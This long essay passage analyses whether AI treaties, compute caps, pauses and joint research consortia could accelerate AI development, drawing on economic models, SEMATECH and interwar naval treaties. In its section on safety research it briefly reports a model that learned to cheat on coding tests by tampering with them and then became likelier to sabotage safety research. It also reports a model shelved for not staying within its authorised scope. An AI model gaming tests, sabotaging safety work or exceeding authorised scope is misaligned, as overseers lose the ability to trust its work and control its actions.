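Economists worry about a similar rush in climate policy. Suppose a government announces a limit on burning coal that starts in five years. Mine owners expect to sell less later, so they sell more now. Prices fall, and power plants burn more coal in the meantime. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this a "green paradox", because a policy meant to reduce pollution increases it.

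Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf believe their 2012 paper, *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, was the first empirical test of this idea. They studied the US Acid Rain Program, which limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit. The program became law in November 1990 but took effect only in January 1995. They compared older plants, which had faced no federal limit before, with newer ones that already had to meet strict standards and so couldn't respond to cheap coal by polluting more.

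| Prediction for the years before the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Coal gets cheaper | Strong evidence that it did |
| Power plants use more coal | No significant increase overall, but plants with more flexibility in buying coal did use more |
| Plants switch to coal with more sulphur | No, and some switched to cleaner coal |

Most plants bought their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so they couldn't easily take advantage of lower prices. In states where regulators had to approve a plant's plans for meeting the new limit, plants seem to have cut sulphur early as a precaution. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf note in *Going Full Circle* that most other work on the green paradox is stylised theory that doesn't assess how much the effect matters for policy.

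The evidence of a rush is clearer in American forests. The Endangered Species Act prohibits landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected species on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can avoid the restrictions by cutting the trees before the bird moves in. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners of plots closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and tended to cut them younger. Protecting a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

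Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of this behaviour in the 1990s. One possible reason is that the government had made protection cheaper for landowners. A draft manual in 1992 halved the area of old forest they had to keep for each colony, and from 1995 owners who protected a base population could get a promise of no further restrictions. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, counts four studies in which the act led landowners to harm habitat.

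An AI developer would have a similar reason to hurry if it could keep using whatever it finished before the deadline. Suppose capabilities normally advance by 10 units a year. Governments announce an agreement that will take effect in a year, and developers advance by 13 units in that year, which puts them 3 units ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The agreement then cuts progress to 5 units a year, 5 below the normal pace, so cancelling the lead takes 7.2 months. If the agreement collapses sooner and developers return to their old pace, AI will be more advanced than it would have been without the agreement.

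A weak agreement has to last longer than a strict one to offset the same rush. If it only cuts progress to 8 units a year, it needs 18 months, whereas a complete stop needs 3.6 months. Longer notice also gives developers more time to rush. With four years' notice, about as long as power plants had, they could gain 12 units, and an agreement that cuts progress to 5 units a year would need almost two and a half years to offset that gain.

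The best reason to doubt this scenario is that frontier developers are already racing. A mine owner can sell next year's coal this year, but a developer has no finished progress in reserve. To speed up, it would need more chips or would have to take chips from other work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that spends half its compute on making its AI more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. In this model, quadrupling the compute for capabilities research only doubles the pace of progress. To go 30 percent faster, as in the example above, the developer would need 69 percent more compute for that research, which would leave only about 15 percent of its total for customers and safety together. The model doesn't cover the time a developer could save by skipping tests, though.

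Companies that expect a limit may also invest in equipment before it starts. Di Maria and colleagues cite a model by Smulders and others in which this early investment increases pollution even though nobody owns a stock of fuel. This model is a closer match to AI, because developers could buy chips early. But new data centres take time to pay for themselves, so a developer that expects a long and strict limit might cancel them instead.

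### More work on whatever the agreement leaves free

Regulators sometimes protect fish by limiting the number of boats, the time they spend fishing or the gear they carry. Di Maria and colleagues note that fishermen then do more of whatever is still allowed, and the pressure on the fish doesn't ease. An agreement that limits compute could have the same problem, because developers could put more effort into algorithms.

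Suppose that, without an agreement, training compute grows fivefold every year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If an agreement holds training compute constant, effective compute still grows threefold. To fully offset the cap, developers would have to improve their algorithms 15-fold a year, which is almost two and a half years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6).

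The rates in this example are assumptions, and the result depends on them:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute without a cap | How much faster algorithms must improve to cancel the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.3 times as fast |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.5 times as fast |
| 4 times | 6 times | 24 times | 1.8 times as fast |
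| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 1.9 times as fast |

The fourfold figure matches Gan's assumption that installed compute doubles every six months.

Developers under a compute cap probably couldn't speed up AI just by moving people and chips to algorithm research. They already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms, and testing new ideas takes compute. A cap on the size of each training run would leave them plenty of chips for small experiments, but a cap on all research compute would slow the work on algorithms too. For the agreement to speed up AI, the extra progress on algorithms would have to exceed the progress lost to the cap.

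But ordinary algorithmic progress is enough to weaken a fixed limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers could match that model within the limit after about 15 months.

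In an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) also sets the initial limit at 10²⁴ operations, but expects countries to lower it as algorithms improve. To keep effective compute constant, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After a little over six years, it would reach 10²¹ operations, the level at which Miotti's treaty initially starts regulating models.

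Lower limits are also harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties with verification. Another is distributed training, in which several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, jointly carry out one large training run. A country could cheat by spreading its work over sites that each look too small to matter.

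### Catching up after a pause

If developers stop training new models while chip factories keep running, whoever resumes training, openly or in secret, will have far more compute than before the pause.

Gan asks how long a pause between two countries could last under these conditions if one country leads the other by six months. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as it got closer.

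Now suppose both countries pause but the follower secretly resumes. If it cheats at the start of the pause, it still needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more chips by then. The gap in capability is the same in each case, but the later the follower cheats, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. Cheating is not worthwhile if the other side has at least a 32 percent chance of finding out in time. Both countries have to pay for enough monitoring to reach that chance, and from month 19 the pause is no longer worth the cost.

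| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and check that they do | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
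| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these months aren't a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more informative, especially for close rivals. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could be worthwhile at first even with a follower that has as much compute as the leader.

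Gan doesn't argue that agreements speed AI up, but the model shows how much time developers could make up after an honest pause. Without one, the leader would need 18 months, as in Gan's earlier model, to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. If both countries pause at the start of this period, Gan's formulas give these results:

| Length of pause | Time the leader needs after restarting | Total time | Delay compared with no pause |
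|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months |

In this model, a three-year pause delays the result by less than two years, because research restarts at eight times the pace it had when the pause began. But no pause, however long, brings the result forward, because pausing takes away research time without changing how fast chips accumulate.

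The agreement could speed AI up overall only if it gave developers something they wouldn't otherwise have had, such as better algorithms. Suppose a cap on training compute lasts two years, and developers respond by improving algorithms twice as fast as usual. Algorithmic efficiency then grows 81-fold instead of ninefold. If the stock of chips meanwhile grows 25-fold, developers can use 2,025 times as much effective compute as soon as the cap ends as when it began. They would have had only 225 times as much without the agreement, or if algorithms had improved at their usual pace during the cap.

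Developers might also buy fewer chips during a pause, which would make the surge smaller. Gan leaves this out by assuming that compute grows at a fixed rate. How many chips developers bought would depend partly on whether they could use them for something else, such as running existing models for customers. In the example, the stock of chips would have to grow almost threefold over two years for developers to end up further along than they would have been without the pause.

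A surge isn't necessarily more dangerous than a steady race, because safety research can continue during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 7 percent if both pause for two years. But this assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries finish, the probability of catastrophe is still 79 percent even with the two-year pause.

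A planned five-year pause would be harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project has proposed one that would start in 2035, once AI is as good as the best human experts. If compute doubled every six months during the pause, and increased research capacity as much as it does in Gan's model, research capacity would be 32 times as high at the end of the pause as at the start.

### Helping rivals learn from the leader

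Countries that want to check on each other have to let inspectors in, and inspectors might learn how the leader builds its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

A leak mainly helps the follower. It speeds up progress in the world's best systems only if the follower overtakes the leader sooner or the leader hurries because its rival is closer, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts. In a simplified version of Gan's model, if knowledge spread from leader to follower twice as fast, the follower would need about 8 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had stopped. In the full model, halving the spread of knowledge gives the leader almost three more months.

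Inspectors can check some things without learning secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups can still be used to answer users' questions but can't be combined to train a large model. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. The two sides could also repeat part of a declared computation in a data centre that both trust. But most of the methods Scher and Thiergart survey still need years of development, and a data centre that both the United States and China trust would be hard to set up.

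Leaks also do less harm while everyone keeps to a pause, because nobody is allowed to use the leaked ideas to train a bigger model. They become dangerous when the agreement ends or someone cheats. Without a limit on training, rivals could use leaked ideas immediately, which is the risk Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report.

### Safety that makes speed acceptable

People may accept faster development if they think it has become safer. Suppose a government tolerates a 1 percent chance of disaster per year, and the risk is proportional to the speed of development. If joint research under an agreement halves the risk at any given speed, developers can go twice as fast within the government's limit.

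This sort of acceleration may be welcome, since the yearly risk stays the same and people get the benefits of AI sooner. It becomes dangerous if the new methods work less well than people think. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that apparent success in making AI follow human intentions could make governments, companies and the public complacent. They think decades without a nuclear war have similarly led countries to behave as if deterrence will always work.

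When Gan's model uses the scenario's own high estimates of risk, safety research makes the leader more willing to race, and that willingness deters the follower from cheating. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race has become survivable enough for the leader to carry out the threat.

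Safety research can also prolong a pause. If both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable to each and lasts about six and a half months longer in Gan's main example. Whether better safety shortens or lengthens restraint therefore depends on who decides when to speed up and what they would lose by racing.

Clear rules might also attract investors who had worried about sudden bans. This is most plausible for agreements like the White House accord, which requires audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. An agreement that stops developers from training more capable models would make the next model less profitable, and Scher and colleagues expect their proposed agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets.

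### Governments that decide to race

A government will accept strict limits on AI only if it believes that AI could soon be extremely powerful. But a government that believes this may also want to build it first. Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence. These politicians would underestimate the danger, but they would also be less likely to attack a rival's AI programme. Negotiators would have to convince them that superintelligent AI is a real possibility. If the talks then failed, each country would know how important the other considered AI, and they would have agreed to no limits.

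In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the US government to race to acquire artificial general intelligence through "a Manhattan Project-like program". Leading American developers didn't publicly support a slowdown until two years later, so their campaign can't have prompted the recommendation. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, so an American programme could itself start the race.

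Governments may enter the race whether or not anyone negotiates. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If so, a treaty wouldn't be the cause of all that involvement, though talks might make it happen sooner. Government involvement also doesn't always lead to racing. In the Intelligence Rising exercises, cooperation usually came from governments that had taken over or partnered with a company.

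The measures used to enforce a treaty could also be useful in an AI race. Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones. A government that left the agreement would then know where almost all the advanced chips in its territory were, and could take control of them faster than it could today.

### How two proposed treaties deal with these problems

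Miotti wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and so do Scher and colleagues. Their proposals start with the same limit on training but differ in what else they restrict.

| Possible source of acceleration | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rush before the start | Bans the possession and use of models above the limit as well as their development | Ban new training above the limit but let people keep using existing AI |
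| Better algorithms | Expects countries to lower the limit over time, with a review at least once a year, but doesn't restrict research on algorithms | Restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| Chips that accumulate | Requires countries to report large concentrations of chips | Track new chips and monitor how their owners use them, without stopping production |
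| Help for rivals | Requires developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities and development | Accept some risk of leaks as the price of verification |
| Safety that makes speed acceptable | Lets an international agency lift the limit if it has compelling evidence of safety | Keep the halt until development can continue safely, possibly for decades |
| Governments that race | Commits countries to negotiate in good faith to prevent an arms race | Put the United States and China in charge and let each check on the other |

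Miotti's treaty gives developers little reason to rush, because they would have to give up any model above the limit once the treaty took effect. That also makes the treaty harder to accept, since it would ban models that people already use, including DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem, but under their proposal a developer that finished a better model just before the deadline might be allowed to keep it and would then face no stronger competitor for years.

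Scher and colleagues would do more to restrict work on algorithms. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so governments would have to rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. The interviews could themselves spread ideas. But if the restrictions worked, they would prevent much of the surge at the end of a pause, because developers would have more chips but no better algorithms.

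Neither proposal would stop chip production, but Scher and colleagues would make it difficult to use new chips in secret by banning groups of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities. Their monitoring would have to cover countries beyond the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries paused together, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

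Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their agreement in stages. This could make it easier for governments to accept, but it would also give developers more warning. In the example of the rush, each extra year of notice means the agreement must last 7.2 months longer before it has slowed AI at all, unless the early stages already prevent developers from speeding up.

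## Whether joint research projects speed progress

Developers might also agree to do research together, often in the hope of making faster progress. But economists have found that when companies plan their research jointly, they can end up doing either more of it or less.

### When coordination leads to more research

The best-known model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In it, two companies that sell the same product first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. Each unit of research lowers a company's own production cost by 1 per item and its rival's by β, the spillover. β ranges from 0, where the rival learns nothing, to 1, where the rival benefits as much as the company that did the research.

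A company that chooses its research alone does this much:

x = m(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two companies plan their research to maximise their joint profit but still compete for customers, each does this much:

x = m(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here m is the highest price anyone would pay minus the original production cost. The price falls by b with each extra item sold, and γ sets the cost of research. The two formulas agree when β is one half. Coordination increases research when β is above one half and reduces it when β is below.

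Suppose that m is 10, b is 1 and γ is 2, so that x units of research cost x². The formulas then give these results:

| Arrangement | Spillover | Research per company | Fall in each company's cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | 0.2 | 2.63 | 3.16 |
| They coordinate research | 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| Each company decides alone | 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.16 |
| They coordinate research | 0.8 | 3.13 | 5.63 |
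| They share all results but set separate budgets | 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| They share all results and set budgets together | 1 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

A company's research takes customers from its rival, but the part that spills over to the rival also lowers the rival's costs. When more than half spills over, the rival gains overall. A company acting alone ignores that gain, so both companies do more research when they coordinate. When less than half spills over, the rival loses overall, so companies that coordinate agree to do less research.

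The last two rows extend the example to companies that share all their results, which is a spillover of 1. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) give integrated laboratories as an example. With a joint budget, full sharing lowers costs more than any other arrangement in the table. But if each company sets its own budget, each leaves too much of the work to the other, and costs fall less than they would without any cooperation. A joint AI project would therefore need rules about who pays as well as who gets the results.

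The model leaves out the race between AI developers, since neither company in it gains anything by being first and research only makes an existing product cheaper. Developers who planned their research together would also have less reason to hurry, so the model may overstate how much coordination would speed them up.

### How much AI research reaches rivals

Spillovers in AI used to be very large. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Leading developers now publish much less about their best models, and Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to keep useful information from its rivals.

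Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage notes that so many people move between companies and countries that developers struggle to keep a competitive advantage through secrecy. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers.

None of this gives a value for β, which also depends on timing. Suppose rivals learn of each discovery six months late. If a discovery stays useful for two years, they benefit for three-quarters of its life, roughly a spillover of 0.75. If something better replaces it after eight months, they benefit for only a quarter, or about 0.25. So the faster AI advances, the less rivals gain from copying late, and the more likely coordination is to reduce research.

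The effect of a joint project also depends on the kind of research. In their correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to spill over more than work on a specific product. Methods for testing whether an AI model deceives people are fairly general, and companies often publish them. If d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model applies to AI, developers acting alone would do too little of this work, and a joint programme would increase it. Coordinating on the details of their next products might instead reduce research on those products.

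### Why SEMATECH's members spent less on research

The most closely studied research consortium is SEMATECH. Fourteen American semiconductor companies that had been losing sales to Japanese rivals founded it in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing. The US government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could still do its own research. Because the contribution was fixed, members could not leave the others to fund the joint research, the way the companies with separate budgets do in the table.

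Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members with other American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's age and usual research spending and for industry-wide changes. Membership reduced total research spending, including contributions to SEMATECH, by about 1.4 percent of sales. In 1991 the reduction came to about $300 million, or 9 percent of what the whole sample would otherwise have spent.

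Irwin and Klenow considered two ways the consortium might work. It might commit members to research that benefits everyone, which could raise their total research spending by up to 1 percent of sales. Or it might let them share the results of research each would otherwise have paid for, which would lower their spending. The estimate fits sharing better. If a member contributed the full 1 percent and its total spending still fell by 1.4 percent of sales, it must have cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales, or $2.40 for each dollar it contributed.

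Joint research can cut spending without slowing progress. Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If a consortium tests it once and shares the results, total spending falls from $140 million to $10 million, and every company learns just as much. If the members then put $30 million of the savings into a new project, they learn more and still spend $100 million less than before.

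Sharing can also lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must both finish the same preliminary work before developing their own products. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, and each product costs another $30 million to develop and would bring in $80 million. Alone, a company would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each makes a $20 million profit, so both go ahead. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where companies do joint and private research in parallel and the two kinds reinforce each other.

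The estimate of lower spending is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow's sample included only six of the 14 members, and their productivity results were too imprecise to show whether members improved faster. Flamm and Wang found reporting errors in the study, and also found that many companies in the sample didn't make semiconductors. When they added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, the results still suggested that members spent somewhat less, but the margins of error were very large. They put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996.

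### Whether SEMATECH made chips improve faster

Evidence on chips suggests that progress sped up. Manufacturers had introduced a new generation of chip technology about every three years. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that SEMATECH set out in the early 1990s to shorten this interval to two years. SEMATECH led an industry-wide plan, or roadmap, in which chip makers and their suppliers worked out which technologies the next generation would need, when each had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could delay the rest.

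The next generation arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted, and the two-year rhythm continued. Prices also fell faster, after adjusting for quality:

| Product | Average yearly price fall, 1991–95 | Average yearly price fall, 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40% | 62% |
| DRAM (the main memory in computers) | 8% | 53% |

This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the change came from SEMATECH. Flamm acknowledges that competition was also intensifying around the world, which gave companies another reason to hurry. He also helped devise the American policy of opening the consortium to foreign companies, so he isn't a neutral observer. But a shared schedule is a plausible cause of faster progress in an industry where one late supplier can delay everyone. The fall in research spending doesn't contradict this explanation, because Irwin and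 Klenow's data end in 1993, before most of the acceleration.

The industry's later experience is a warning for AI developers, because the coordination that had helped companies speed up didn't help them slow down, even when many of them might have preferred to. An earlier version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act had given that coordination some protection from antitrust law. Each new generation was so expensive that people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower cycle, which would have made companies more profitable. By the time Flamm wrote, no company had slowed down, because doing so risked losing to rivals that kept the two-year pace.

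SEMATECH is only one consortium, but Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied a large number of government-sponsored consortia in Japan that began between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other and when they concentrated on basic research. They tended to do worse when members competed to sell similar products, though this result was less robust.

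Frontier developers only partly meet these criteria. They have a lot to learn from each other, but they sell very similar products. A consortium on basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's internal workings, looks more promising than one that builds a new chatbot. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, though, and AI companies keep many of their best ideas secret instead of patenting them.

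### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is a European physics laboratory where many countries share instruments that would be too expensive for one country alone. People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects with very different aims, including building the world's most capable AI systems.

| | Brundage | CFG | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A growing coalition of companies and countries | EU countries and close partners such as the UK and Canada | A coalition of democracies led by the United States, which others can join |
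| What happens to other developers | They fall far behind | They carry on | Members stop frontier training outside the project |
| Expected effect on speed | Slower until security and safety are ready, then faster | Europe catches up and may eventually advance the frontier | Faster at first, with the option of slowing down later |

Brundage, a co-author with Askell and Hadfield of the 2019 paper on cooperation, would have participants first design secure chips and data centres together, then speed up safety research and agree on a plan, and only then build AI well beyond human intelligence. He thinks a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time when safety required it, and that a small rival would gain little by cutting corners because it still couldn't catch up.

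Security measures could slow a joint project. Brundage suggests keeping some research teams from learning each other's methods, so that one leak doesn't expose everything. But a joint project is supposed to be faster because its researchers share what they know, so keeping them apart would reduce its advantage over separate companies.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, mainly wants Europe to catch up in AI. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would fund outside researchers and run its own laboratories, and it should be able "one day" to advance the most capable systems. The institution would add another AI developer without removing any. Its effect on the frontier would probably be small at first, since Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to CFG.

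The research group Forethought is the most explicit that a joint project would speed up AI progress. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise have been. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner because the project would have a monopoly, and so could slow down or stop at critical moments. It argues that even a pause of a few months might be very valuable.

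If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier example of a compute cap, a run three times as large arrives about 8 months early, and one ten times as large about 17 months early. The project would delay AI only if its pauses added up to more than the time gained. If it paused for six months after a tenfold increase, it would still be 11 months ahead of the old schedule. This assumes that only compute limits progress.

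A monopoly can slow its research but may not want to. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when spillovers are large, two companies do the most research if they merge both research and sales. At a spillover of 0.8, each does 3.78 units, compared with 3.13 if they coordinate only research, because merged companies keep more of the profit from their discoveries. Governments running a joint project might care less about profit, but they could still want to stay ahead of a country outside it.

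In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's examples of major decisions don't include pausing development. If a pause needed only a simple majority, the United States alone could decide whether to start one.

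A single project could also slow progress unintentionally. Forethought worries about bureaucracy and reduced innovation. Suppose four companies each try a different approach, and each has a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. A merged project that backs only one approach would match that only if its extra resources raised that approach's chance from 30 to 76 percent. CFG proposes that its institution pursue several ambitious directions at once, which reduces this problem but leaves less money for each direction.

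### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Some supporters of strict limits on AI think joint research projects are a distraction. The most politically realistic version is a new European laboratory that tries to catch up, which would do little to make American or Chinese systems safer. Merging all the leading developers while pausing outside development would do much more, but the developers' leaders would probably refuse. A research institute that tests models but has no power over them wouldn't change a developer's incentives much.

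The alternative is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. Governments would first agree on red lines, meaning things no AI system or developer may do, and then set up an agency to check compliance. They could settle the technical details later, as the EU did when it passed the AI Act before defining every threshold. An agency wouldn't pool researchers or chips, which is the main way a joint project speeds up AI, though inspectors could still spread secrets.

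This argument holds only if enforcement and political will are scarcer than technical knowledge. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, inspectors can stop a developer from building one, but someone would still have to work out how to build it safely, and a joint project might do that faster.

Forethought's joint project relies on countries keeping their promise to stop frontier training outside it, so they would need a way to check on each other. But an inspection agency could work without a joint laboratory. This seems to me a good reason to start with inspections, which would be useful whether or not governments later built anything together.

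### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A joint project that worked only on safety could speed up AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly for safety, because people can often recognise what they want from an AI system without being able to define it. In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

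OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the industry.

It is harder to say how much this safety research sped up AI. Companies wanted helpful models anyway, and training on examples of good answers achieves some of the same improvement. Christiano argued in 2023 that avoiding the method would have slowed progress for a while, but that people would have underestimated what the models could do and progress would have jumped more suddenly later. A pause could lead to a similar surge.

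Research on reward hacking is a more recent case. A model hacks its reward when it cheats to get a high score, for example by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Preventing reward hacking therefore makes a model safer. It also makes the model more useful for building the next one, because a model that solves problems instead of cheating is a better programmer.

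In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A method that solved this problem would make the model less dangerous and remove OpenAI's stated reason for holding it back. If OpenAI shared the method, its rivals could also release similar models sooner.

Developers could limit this effect by choosing joint projects that improve safety without improving the product, such as tests for biological weapons skills or better protection for model weights. But some of the most important safety problems, including how to make an AI system do what people intend, are also commercial problems. Joint research on those problems gives developers more time to prepare only if it speeds up safety methods more than dangerous capabilities. For example, if it brings a safety method forward by six months and a dangerous capability forward by two, developers gain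 four months.

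## What past treaties did to the pace of technology

Most joint research projects aim to speed up a technology, while arms control and environmental treaties usually aim to hold one back. Some of these treaties have nevertheless sped up work on technologies they didn't restrict. We know from records what people built under each treaty, but we can only guess what they would have built without it.

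### Battleships, cruisers and aircraft carriers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent a naval arms race. It stopped almost all battleship building for ten years and capped the total weight of each navy's battleships, at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The British and Japanese welcomed the pause but objected to the ratio between the caps, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

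The limit on battleships held. Most signatories scrapped many of them, according to a U.S. Navy history. Britain finished two new ones under an exception, but the United States didn't start building a new one until 1937.

The navies turned to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty capped a cruiser's size at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers. Navies then built up to the cap. The first American "treaty cruisers", the Pensacola class, weighed just under 10,000 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. According to the student research site StMU Research Scholars, the maximum size had become the minimum. Total cruiser tonnage stayed unlimited for eight years, until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped it. But large cruisers existed before the 1922 treaty. Britain already had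 some of nearly 10,000 tons, and had wanted a cap high enough to keep them.

The treaty affected aircraft carriers more directly. It let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from ships it would otherwise have had to scrap (treaty text, San Diego State University). The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan the Akagi and the Kaga, according to the specialist blog Naval Gazing (2018). The treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers in total. At the time, its only carrier was a converted coal ship of about 11,500 tons, which it was just finishing. The two conversions took up 66,000 tons, and by 1940 the navy had used almost all of the rest. The cap was so far above what any country had that it worked more as permission to expand than as a limit.

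The US Navy would probably have built carriers without the treaty. It had set up an aviation bureau in 1921, before the treaty, and the historian John Kuehn, interviewed in U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), rejects the idea that the navy undervalued air power between the wars. But without the treaty, the navy would have spent much of its money on battleships and might not have had two huge hulls to spare for carriers. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's book in *Agents of Innovation*, thinks Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty made the US Navy stronger by 1941. I find a narrower claim more convincing, that the treaty brought large carriers forward by some years. The aircraft that made carriers so powerful in the Second World War also improved for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

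### Nuclear tests moved underground

After the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 collapsed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more often, on average, than they had before:

| | Tests before 1963 | Average per year | Tests from 1964 on | Average per year |
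|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 300, from 1945 | 17 | About 680, until 1992 | 23 |
| Soviet Union | About 220, from 1949 | 16 | About 490, until 1990 | 18 |

A different baseline reverses this result. The two countries carried out about 240 tests in 1961 and 1962, when both were making up for lost time, and just over 100 in 1964 and 1965. If the pace of 1962 would have continued without the treaty, the treaty can be credited with a large reduction, even though testing increased relative to the pace over the whole period since 1945.

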